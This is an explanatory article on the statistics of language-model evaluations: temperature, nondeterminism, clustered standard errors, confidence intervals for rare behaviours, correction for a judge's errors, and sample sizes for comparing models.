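# Repeated sampling, behavioural fingerprints and out-of-distribution detection in the evaluation of language models

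## What an evaluation of a language model samples

A language model is a program that continues text. It receives a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and produces an answer. An evaluation tests how the model behaves. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, and a judge decides whether each output shows a given behaviour. The judge may be a person, a written rule or a second language model. The behaviour may be anything the judge can recognise, such as a correct answer to an exam question, a refusal or an invented citation. The result is usually a behaviour rate, which is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, over a stated distribution of prompts and at stated sampling settings.

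An evaluator who has measured such a rate normally wants to draw a conclusion about the model in use. This requires knowing how often the behaviour occurs, whether the model now in use is the one the evaluator tested, and whether the test covered the kind of input that users send. Evaluators assess frequency with repeated sampling and statistical tests. They check identity with behavioural fingerprints, which are records of how a model tends to answer chosen prompts. They check coverage with out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike those in a stated reference set, usually the prompts of the evaluation.

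### An output is a random draw

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

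$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support system that has to choose its next step from four tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next step | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
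| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

TheScores are the same at every temperature, but the chance of a denial rises roughly a hundredfold, from about 1 in 1,260 at the lowest temperature to about 1 in 13 at the highest. A behaviour rate is therefore incomplete without its temperature, and leaving the temperature out matters most for unlikely behaviours.

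The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after all the tokens before it. The per-prompt probability is the probability that one fixed prompt produces the behaviour when the evaluator samples the model once. It is the sum of these products over every output that the judge would mark as showing the behaviour. In practice nobody can compute this sum, because there are too many possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of only 20 tokens. The evaluator instead estimates the probability by sending the prompt many times and counting the outputs that the judge marks.

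### What changes between two runs of one test

Two teams can run nominally the same test on the same model and get different rates, because the model's responses are drawn at random or because the teams chose different prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions the evaluator could have asked. Another equally good sample would contain a few more easy questions or a few more hard ones.

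Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this second kind of variation "data noise" and the variation from the draw "prediction noise". The total variance is the sum of the data variance and the prediction variance. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to a given question, its count would vary by about 5 (one standard deviation) from one sample of 100 questions to another, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better. Drawing more answers to each question reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise, which only more questions can reduce. For the same reason, repeated answers to one prompt form a cluster and do not count as independent observations.

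A language model used as a judge can also vary between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four such judges ten times each over the same answers, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts for which the judge picks the better of two answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Averaging removes much of this variation, and Gemini's lists of the top models were the same in all ten runs. Disagreement between judges is a bigger problem, and rerunning a single judge cannot reveal it. The Gemini and Sonnet judges ranked 18–29% of model pairs in opposite orders, though answers cut off at a length limit affected those figures.

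*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of this literature, also lists hardware and the environment as sources of variation outside the model. The environment matters mainly for agents, which are models that call tools and act on the results. If a webpage or a database row has changed since the previous run, the model faces a different problem under the same prompt.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

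Setting the temperature to zero should make the same prompt give the same output. The formula above would divide by zero at that setting, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, without using random numbers. This is called greedy decoding.

A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Since no completion appeared more than 78 times, those 992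 must later have split into many different completions.

The cause is that a computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and its numerical routines group their additions differently for different batch sizes. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of the scores for a prompt, and with them which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

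*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of such a tie. In one run, a small reasoning model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on.

Researchers disagree about why the order of additions varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab objects that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives results identical to the last bit, and attributes the variation to batch size instead. Its best evidence is that all 1,000 Feynman completions came out identical when it used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models,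 accepted this explanation and built a deterministic mode on it, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial on a smaller model, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. It also holds only for one combination of hardware and software. As of November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes temperature-zero variation as a fact of production systems.

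Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding differences change a test score by running greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was 1.04 points. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points, and the larger spread is probably due as much to the small test as to the rounding. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the spread on the AIME fell to zero.

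Language-model judges also give varying verdicts at temperature 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

At zero, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) adds, GPT-4.1-mini still wavered on 7 of 29 questions.

Even on a perfectly repeatable server, a test at temperature zero would not measure what most evaluators want to know. Miller imagines a test of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1. At temperature 1, the model scores two thirds on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question on which its chance of being right was above one half, and its score rises to three quarters. Testing at temperature zero can also hide a behaviour. If a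 single choice between two tokens decides whether a model complies with a bad request, and compliance has a probability of 30%, the model will never comply in a test at temperature zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, which seems right unless users will also get the model at the lower temperature.

Serving effects persist when sampling at the normal temperature, because they shift the token probabilities themselves (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). They usually matter less there, because random sampling already adds far more variation than a change of a few percentage points in one token's probability.

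Some current models no longer let an evaluator choose the temperature, so their outputs are random draws at a setting the provider controls. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from their requests unless they have switched reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra does not allow reasoning to be switched off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

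### Checkpoint, endpoint and product

"The model" can mean several things, and a test result applies to only one of them. A checkpoint is a fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produced. An endpoint is an address through which a provider serves what it says is a particular checkpoint. A product, such as a chat app, adds instructions, tools and filters to an endpoint.

Most evaluators outside the laboratories never have direct access to a checkpoint. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes a deployed model as usually "a name behind an API", the interface through which programs send requests. The name may be an alias. OpenAI routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, and could later point the alias to another model. To guard against silent changes, providers offer snapshots, names that lock in a specific version, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains. One checkpoint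 can also be served through many endpoints. Anthropic lists six routes to Claude Fable 5.2, through its own service and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

A provider can change the answers without changing the checkpoint. It may store the weights at lower precision to save money, or alter how long the model reasons before answering. It may also add a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the Claude apps begin every conversation with one, that updates to it do not apply to the API, and that some versions are unpublished. A refusal rate measured through the API therefore does not measure the app's refusal rate, even if both run identical weights. An evaluator also cannot assume that an API adds nothing. In Parikh's audit, a one-line question counted as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok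 4.7.

### Testing a hypothesis by counting

Suppose a model is known from long experience to refuse a borderline request in half of all draws. After the provider announces an update, an evaluator sends the request 100 more times and counts 61 refusals. Has the per-prompt probability of refusal changed?

The null hypothesis is that the probability of refusal is still 0.5. If so, the number of refusals should vary around 50 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The p-value is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis, of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed. Here that means 61 or more refusals, or 39 or fewer, and the p-value is 3.5%. Evaluators commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, so here they would conclude that the probability has changed. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which would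 also depend on how plausible a change was beforehand.

An evaluator who follows this rule will raise an alarm over an unchanged model 3.5% of the time, which is the false positive rate. Because counts are whole numbers, the next possible limits, 60 and 40, would raise the rate to 5.7%. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size. If the true probability had risen to 0.6, the test would detect it only about 46% of the time with 100 draws. The power would be about 98% with 400 draws, or with 100 draws if the true probability had risen to 0.7. So a count of 58, with a p-value of 13%, would have been poor evidence that the update changed nothing.

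A confidence interval is often more useful than a verdict, because it shows which values remain plausible. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value caused by random sampling. For an estimate of 0.61 from 100 draws, it is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 100), or about 0.049. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval from 51% to 71%. Intervals made this way should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For a single probability, this problem is slight near one half, even at 100 draws, but becomes serious near 0 or 1.

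New weights, a new system prompt or a different reasoning setting could each produce the 61 refusals, so the refusals alone don't identify the cause. To test whether two endpoints differ at all, an evaluator can compare their answers to many prompts at once, with the null hypothesis that both answer from the same distribution. An out-of-distribution detector's false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags as unfamiliar.

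## Estimating how often a model shows a behaviour

A behaviour rate is an average of per-prompt probabilities. If p(x) is the probability that prompt x produces the behaviour, and D is the distribution from which the evaluator draws prompts, the rate is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)]$$

The rate at which a model shows a behaviour depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Suppose a model invents a citation in 1% of its answers to everyday questions and in 40% of its answers to questions about obscure research papers. If 5% of the prompts are about obscure papers, the overall rate is about 3%. If half of them are, it is just over 20%. Both figures are correct, but either is hard to use unless the report describes the prompts.

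Test authors rarely draw their prompts at random from a distribution they have defined. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling from a defined set of tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was readily available. The paper illustrates the risk with benchmarks that reuse AIME problems. Students sit AIME without calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. The formula for a standard error assumes that the prompts are random draws from D. When they are not, the standard error describes the uncertainty about a population of prompts that resembles the test, which may not be the population the evaluator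 cares about.

### More prompts or more answers to each prompt

If every output comes from a different, independently drawn prompt, the standard error of a rate estimated from n outputs is √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n), where θ̂ is the observed share. Evaluators often send each prompt several times instead. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

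$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p(x)] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{K}\right)$$

Var[p(x)] is the variance between prompts, which Wang calls data noise, and E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] is the variance within prompts, or prediction noise. Only the prediction noise shrinks as K grows.

Miller considers a case where the per-prompt probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-prompt part of the variance is then 1/12 and the within-prompt part is 1/6. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the between-prompt part remains.

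An evaluator who can sample only a fixed number of outputs should therefore usually draw each one from a new prompt. In Miller's case, 1,000 outputs give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 prompts answered once each, 3.2 points with 100 prompts answered ten times each, and 6.6 points with 20 prompts answered 50 times each. Repeated answers make more sense when good prompts take a lot of work to write, or when the evaluator wants to know the probability of the behaviour on each prompt.

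Suppose an evaluator sends 20 prompts 50 times each, and 30 of the 1,000 outputs show the behaviour. The estimated rate is 3%. Treating the outputs as independent gives a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/1000), or 0.54 percentage points, which would be about right if every prompt had the same 3% probability. But suppose all 30 came from one prompt, which produced the behaviour in 60% of its answers, while the other 19 never produced it. Treating each prompt's rate as one observation gives a standard deviation of 13.4 points, so the standard error of the average is 13.4/√20, or 3.0 points. The 1,000 outputs estimate the rate about as precisely as 32 independent ones would.

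Running the whole test again would not reveal this. On the same 20 prompts, the rate would typically move by only about 0.35 points between runs, because only the answers to the one susceptible prompt vary. Wang points out that the published confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, measure only this run-to-run variation. The 0.35-point figure is the right one when only the tested prompts matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about other prompts needs the 3.0-point figure.

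### Clustered standard errors

When clusters differ in size, or when the evaluator has a list of individual outputs and not a tidy grid, a more general formula does the same job. For yes-or-no outcomes and N outputs in total, the formula that Miller gives amounts to

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(k_c - N_c\,\hat\theta\right)^2}$$

where cluster c has N_c outputs, k_c of which show the behaviour. The bracket is the cluster's surplus or shortfall of cases compared with the overall rate. If outputs in a cluster are no more alike than outputs from different clusters, these differences stay small and the result is close to the standard error that assumes independence. In the example with 20 prompts, the susceptible prompt has 30 cases where the overall rate would give it 1.5, and each of the others falls short by 1.5. The formula gives √(28.5² + 19 × 1.5²)/1000,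 or 2.9 points. The small difference from 3.0 arises because it in effect divides by the number of prompts, 20, where the usual standard deviation divides by 19.

Clusters also arise when the evaluator asks each question only once. Reading tests such as DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about one passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on these tests, in points:

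| Test | Questions | Clusters | SE assuming independence | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The ratio depends on how large the clusters are and how alike their members are. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three. MGSM has ten versions of each problem, so if a model always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the ratio would be √10, or about 3.2. The measured ratio is 1.88, so translations of a problem share some of their difficulty but far from all of it. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests are probably too narrow.

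### How the noise divides in practice

The benefit of sampling extra answers depends on how the variance in real tests splits between prediction noise and data noise. Wang measured both for the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. Prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per model to each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth.

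These figures overstate how much repeated answers help in measuring a single model's rate. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the difficulty that the two share, and with it much of the data noise. Wang also finds that a model's accuracies on individual questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average accuracy. Under that distribution, data noise makes up half of the variance for a single model, so extra answers could remove at most the other half. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the split could be different for refusals or deception, particularly if a few prompts account for most cases.

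Estimating the between-prompt variance from only a few answers per prompt requires a correction for chance. If every prompt had a 3% probability of showing the behaviour and received five answers, most prompts would show 0% and a few would show 20%, even though the prompts did not differ. Wang's correction subtracts the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) over the prompts from the variance of p̂, where p̂ is the observed share for a prompt and K is the number of answers per prompt. In a trial with five answers per question, leaving out the correction produced errors of about 70% in the data variance of the difference between models, even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions does not help because the bias is present for every question. The standard error of the overall rate needs no correction because it should include chance variation in the answers.

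### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature can reduce the within-prompt variance, but it may increase the between-prompt variance by the same amount. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each of these probabilities becomes 0 or 1, so the within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. An estimate from one answer per question is as noisy as before, and sampling more answers per question no longer reduces the noise.

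Wang found something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Sampling at temperature zero also changes the measured rate. If a single token decides the outcome in the example with 20 prompts, the susceptible prompt would produce the behaviour every time, and the rate would rise from 3% to 5%.

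If the first token of the answer determines the outcome, as in a multiple-choice test without written reasoning, the evaluator can use that token's probability as the score. This removes the within-prompt part of the variance without changing the temperature. Miller calculates that it cuts the variance by the full two thirds in the evenly spread case. The method requires access to token probabilities, and it does not work when the model reasons before it answers.

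### Intervals for small samples and low rates

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is poor when there are few draws or the rate is near zero, because counts cannot fall below zero and their distribution is therefore lopsided. The standard error also comes from the same data as the estimate, so a sample that happens to contain too few cases of the behaviour gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

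When a behaviour's true rate is 2%, about 13% of samples of 100 independent outputs contain no cases of it. In those samples, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point zero, which would mean that the behaviour never happens. Mostly for this reason, the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions, drawing the true rates evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all rates, and the intervals did worse when the true rate was near 0 or 1.

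The Wilson interval fixes most of this with a small change. It contains every rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, but it computes the standard error from θ and not from the estimate. Solving for θ gives

$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

At a true rate of 2% and 100 outputs, this interval contains the truth 95% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95%, so it is usually wider than it has to be. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the evaluator believed before the test. With a uniform prior, k cases in n outputs lead to a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution for the rate, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 2 cases in 100 outputs, the four methods give:

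| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.6% to 7.0% |

The negative lower end is obviously wrong, but the low upper end is more dangerous because an evaluator could use it to rule out a rate of 6%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, separately simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and also chose the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate. Both warn against the bootstrap at these sizes. This popular method resamples the observed data many times, with replacement, and takes the range of the results as the interval.

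When the sample is small, even a good method can give an interval too wide to be very informative. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice given by language models, reports a rate of 22.9% for DeepSeek-V3 on one family of prompts, based on 35 responses. The Wilson interval for 8 cases in 35 is 12% to 39%. The paper sensibly recommends treating such figures as a ranking, not as precise values.

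The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independent outputs (Chandrahas, 2026). For the 30 cases in 1,000 outputs, Wilson gives 2.1% to 4.3%, which is far too narrow if all 30 came from one prompt. Chandrahas's software library, *evalci*, handles repeated answers by resampling whole clusters, which here means drawing 20 prompts with replacement from the original 20, along with all their answers. The susceptible prompt is missing from 36% of these draws and appears three times in some others, so the interval is 0% to 9%. The lower end cannot be right, since the behaviour did occur, and the upper end is probably too low. One prompt in 20 was susceptible, and the Wilson interval for that share is 0.9% to 24%. If susceptible prompts produce the behaviour 60% of the time, the overall rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

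Bowyer and colleagues handle clusters with a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own probability, drawn from a Beta distribution centred on the overall rate. The model jointly estimates the overall rate and the spread between clusters. In their simulations of clustered data, this was the only method whose intervals contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. Even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because the simulated data had the same structure that the model assumes.

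A common objection to Bayesian intervals is that the prior is arbitrary. A uniform prior treats rates of 90% and 1% as equally plausible, which is odd for a rare behaviour. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated rates that did not match the prior, the intervals for independent questions were too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew. In a safety test, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

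Miller recommends the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands of questions but decline to say how many are enough to make it safe. For a rare behaviour, the number of different prompts that produced it is probably a better guide to whether the approximation is safe than the number of outputs.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

All of these intervals assume that the judge is always right. Two numbers describe how often it is not. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of outputs with the behaviour that the judge flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of outputs without the behaviour that it passes. The judge's observed rate q is on average

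$$q = \mathrm{Se}\cdot\theta + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 10 show the behaviour, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990. The observed rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and 85% of the flags are false. Yet the judge is correct on 95% of outputs, so a simple check of its agreement with humans would look reassuring. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, would be only 0.25.

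*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge inflates low rates and deflates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is one third for the judge in this example. Most behaviours that worry safety evaluators are rarer than that, so false flags usually distort the estimate more than missed cases do.

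If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Solving the equation for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{q + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

Here it gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085/0.85, or 1%, which is the true rate. But a small error in the assumed specificity changes the result a lot. If the evaluator assumes 95% and the real figure is 94%, the corrected rate is 2.2%. If the real figure is 96%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero.

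In practice the evaluator estimates the error rates by having people label a calibration set, and the interval should reflect that uncertainty too. Lee and colleagues derive the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\frac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\frac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}$$

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of calibration outputs without and with the behaviour. With 1,000 independent test outputs and 200 calibration outputs of each kind, the standard error in the example is 2.0 points, twice the rate itself. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so running the judge on more outputs would hardly help. Lee and colleagues propose dividing the human labels unequally to narrow the interval, and for a rare behaviour nearly all of them should go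 to outputs without it. It may be simpler to have a person read everything the judge flags. In the example that is about 59 outputs per 1,000, and it removes the false flags, leaving only the missed cases to correct for.

If the judge is lenient, missed cases can far outnumber false flags, and the reported rate will be too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of agents that carry out transactions for customers, calculates that a judge with a sensitivity of about 20% and no false flags would report a rate of 10% when the true rate is about 50%. In one of its datasets the judge flagged nothing, so reweighting the flags could not recover the true rate. The paper argues that without human labels a judged rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate, which is correct unless someone has measured the judge's sensitivity to the failures in question.

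The correction also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the test as in the calibration set. If they are, the formula stays unbiased even when the share of positive cases differs between the two sets, which Lee and colleagues count as an advantage. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that sensitivity and specificity may differ if people label a convenient set of examples, since the judge may be less accurate on the riskiest content. It recommends drawing the validation examples by the same sampling design as the test.

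*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses mechanical checks before the judge so that its estimate depends less on the correction. If these checks find violations in a share m of runs, the estimate is m + (1 − m)θ̂, where θ̂ is the judge's corrected violation rate in the remaining runs. Because the judge's error rates come from a pilot audit, the paper presents the uncorrected figures as its main result and the corrected ones as a sensitivity analysis. This is cautious, but the judge flags too many runs, so the uncorrected estimate is probably too high.

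Another method, prediction-powered inference, does not use the two error rates. People label a sample of the outputs, which must be random, and the evaluator subtracts their rate from the judge's rate on that sample. Subtracting this difference from the judge's rate on all the outputs gives the corrected estimate. Arawjo suggests as a rule of thumb that the method is worthwhile when the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and human ones is at least 0.4. At 0.4, each human label provides about as much information as 1.5 labels would without the judge. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use. The judge in the example above, which is right 95% of the time, would have a squared correlation of 0.13.

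### How often published evaluations report uncertainty

Most published benchmarks do not answer these questions. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 445 papers in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, and practice has improved somewhat since.

Arawjo writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies have begun to show error bars more often, but the bars usually extend one standard error either side of the estimate. Such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time at best, and many charts do not label it. Readers who know that a bar shows one standard error can roughly double its length to get a 95% interval. The only report Arawjo came across that used 95% intervals was by METR, which evaluates AI models.

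Error bars can be ambiguous even when they are labelled. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and objects that it does not give the confidence level. A bigger problem may be that resampling within problems, taken literally, measures only the noise in the answers and leaves out the choice of problems. In the example with 20 prompts, leaving that out gave an uncertainty of 0.35 points instead of 3.0. Miller suggests that authors report the standard error, the number of questions and the number of clusters with every score.

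## Testing whether the rate differs between models, conditions or dates

A difference between two measured rates is less certain than either rate, because each has its own sampling error. If a model's probability of refusing a borderline request was exactly one half before an update, 61 refusals out of 100 after the update give a p-value of 3.5%. If the evaluator knows only that the model refused 50 times out of 100 before the update, the p-value is about 12%.

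When the two sets of outputs are independent, the variances of the estimated rates add, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. If one model shows a behaviour in 30 of 1,000 independent outputs and another in 50 of 1,000, the 95% Wilson intervals overlap (2.1% to 4.3% and 3.8% to 6.5%), but the p-value for the difference is about 2%.

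### Giving both models the same prompts

If both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract one result from the other on each prompt and analyse the differences. Miller gives the standard error of this paired comparison as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. It is usually positive, because prompts that cause trouble for one model tend to cause trouble for another. An unlucky selection of prompts then shifts both rates in the same direction, and the shift largely cancels in the difference. If the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference without a single extra output.

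When each prompt has one yes-or-no result per model, McNemar's test compares two models using only the prompts on which they disagree. Suppose an evaluator sends 500 prompts to a model before and after an update, and the behaviour appears on 15 prompts before and 25 after. An unpaired test gives a p-value of 11%. If 12 prompts produced the behaviour both times, then 3 produced it only before the update and 13 only after. Had the update changed nothing, each of these 16 prompts would have been equally likely to produce the behaviour only before or only after, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would have a probability of 2.1%.

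The gain depends on the 12 shared prompts. If every prompt had the same small probability of producing the behaviour, the two sets of cases would hardly overlap, r would be close to zero and pairing would achieve almost nothing. With K answers from each model to each of n prompts, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p_A(x)-p_B(x)] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_A(x)(1-p_A(x))]+\mathbb{E}[p_B(x)(1-p_B(x))]}{K}\right)$$

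The first term is often small for two versions of one model, so repeated answers help more in this comparison than in estimating a single rate.

Paired comparisons still need to account for clusters. In an illustration with invented models, Miller gives one model 78.0% and another 75.3% on the 2,500 questions of MGSM. Treating the questions as independent puts the lead between 0.2 and 5.2 points, which looks like a real difference. Paired standard errors that treat the ten translations of each problem as a cluster widen the interval to between −0.7 and 6.1 points, so the lead is no longer significant.

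### How many outputs a comparison needs

An evaluator should work out the required sample size before the test. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that limit 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true difference must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

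$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\theta_A(1-\theta_A)+\theta_B(1-\theta_B)]}{(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2}$$

independent outputs per model. For rates of 3% and 5%, this is 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0475)/0.0004, or about 1,500. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

| True rates | Outputs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 3% and 10% | 190 |
| 3% and 6% | 750 |
| 3% and 5% | 1,500 |
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 |
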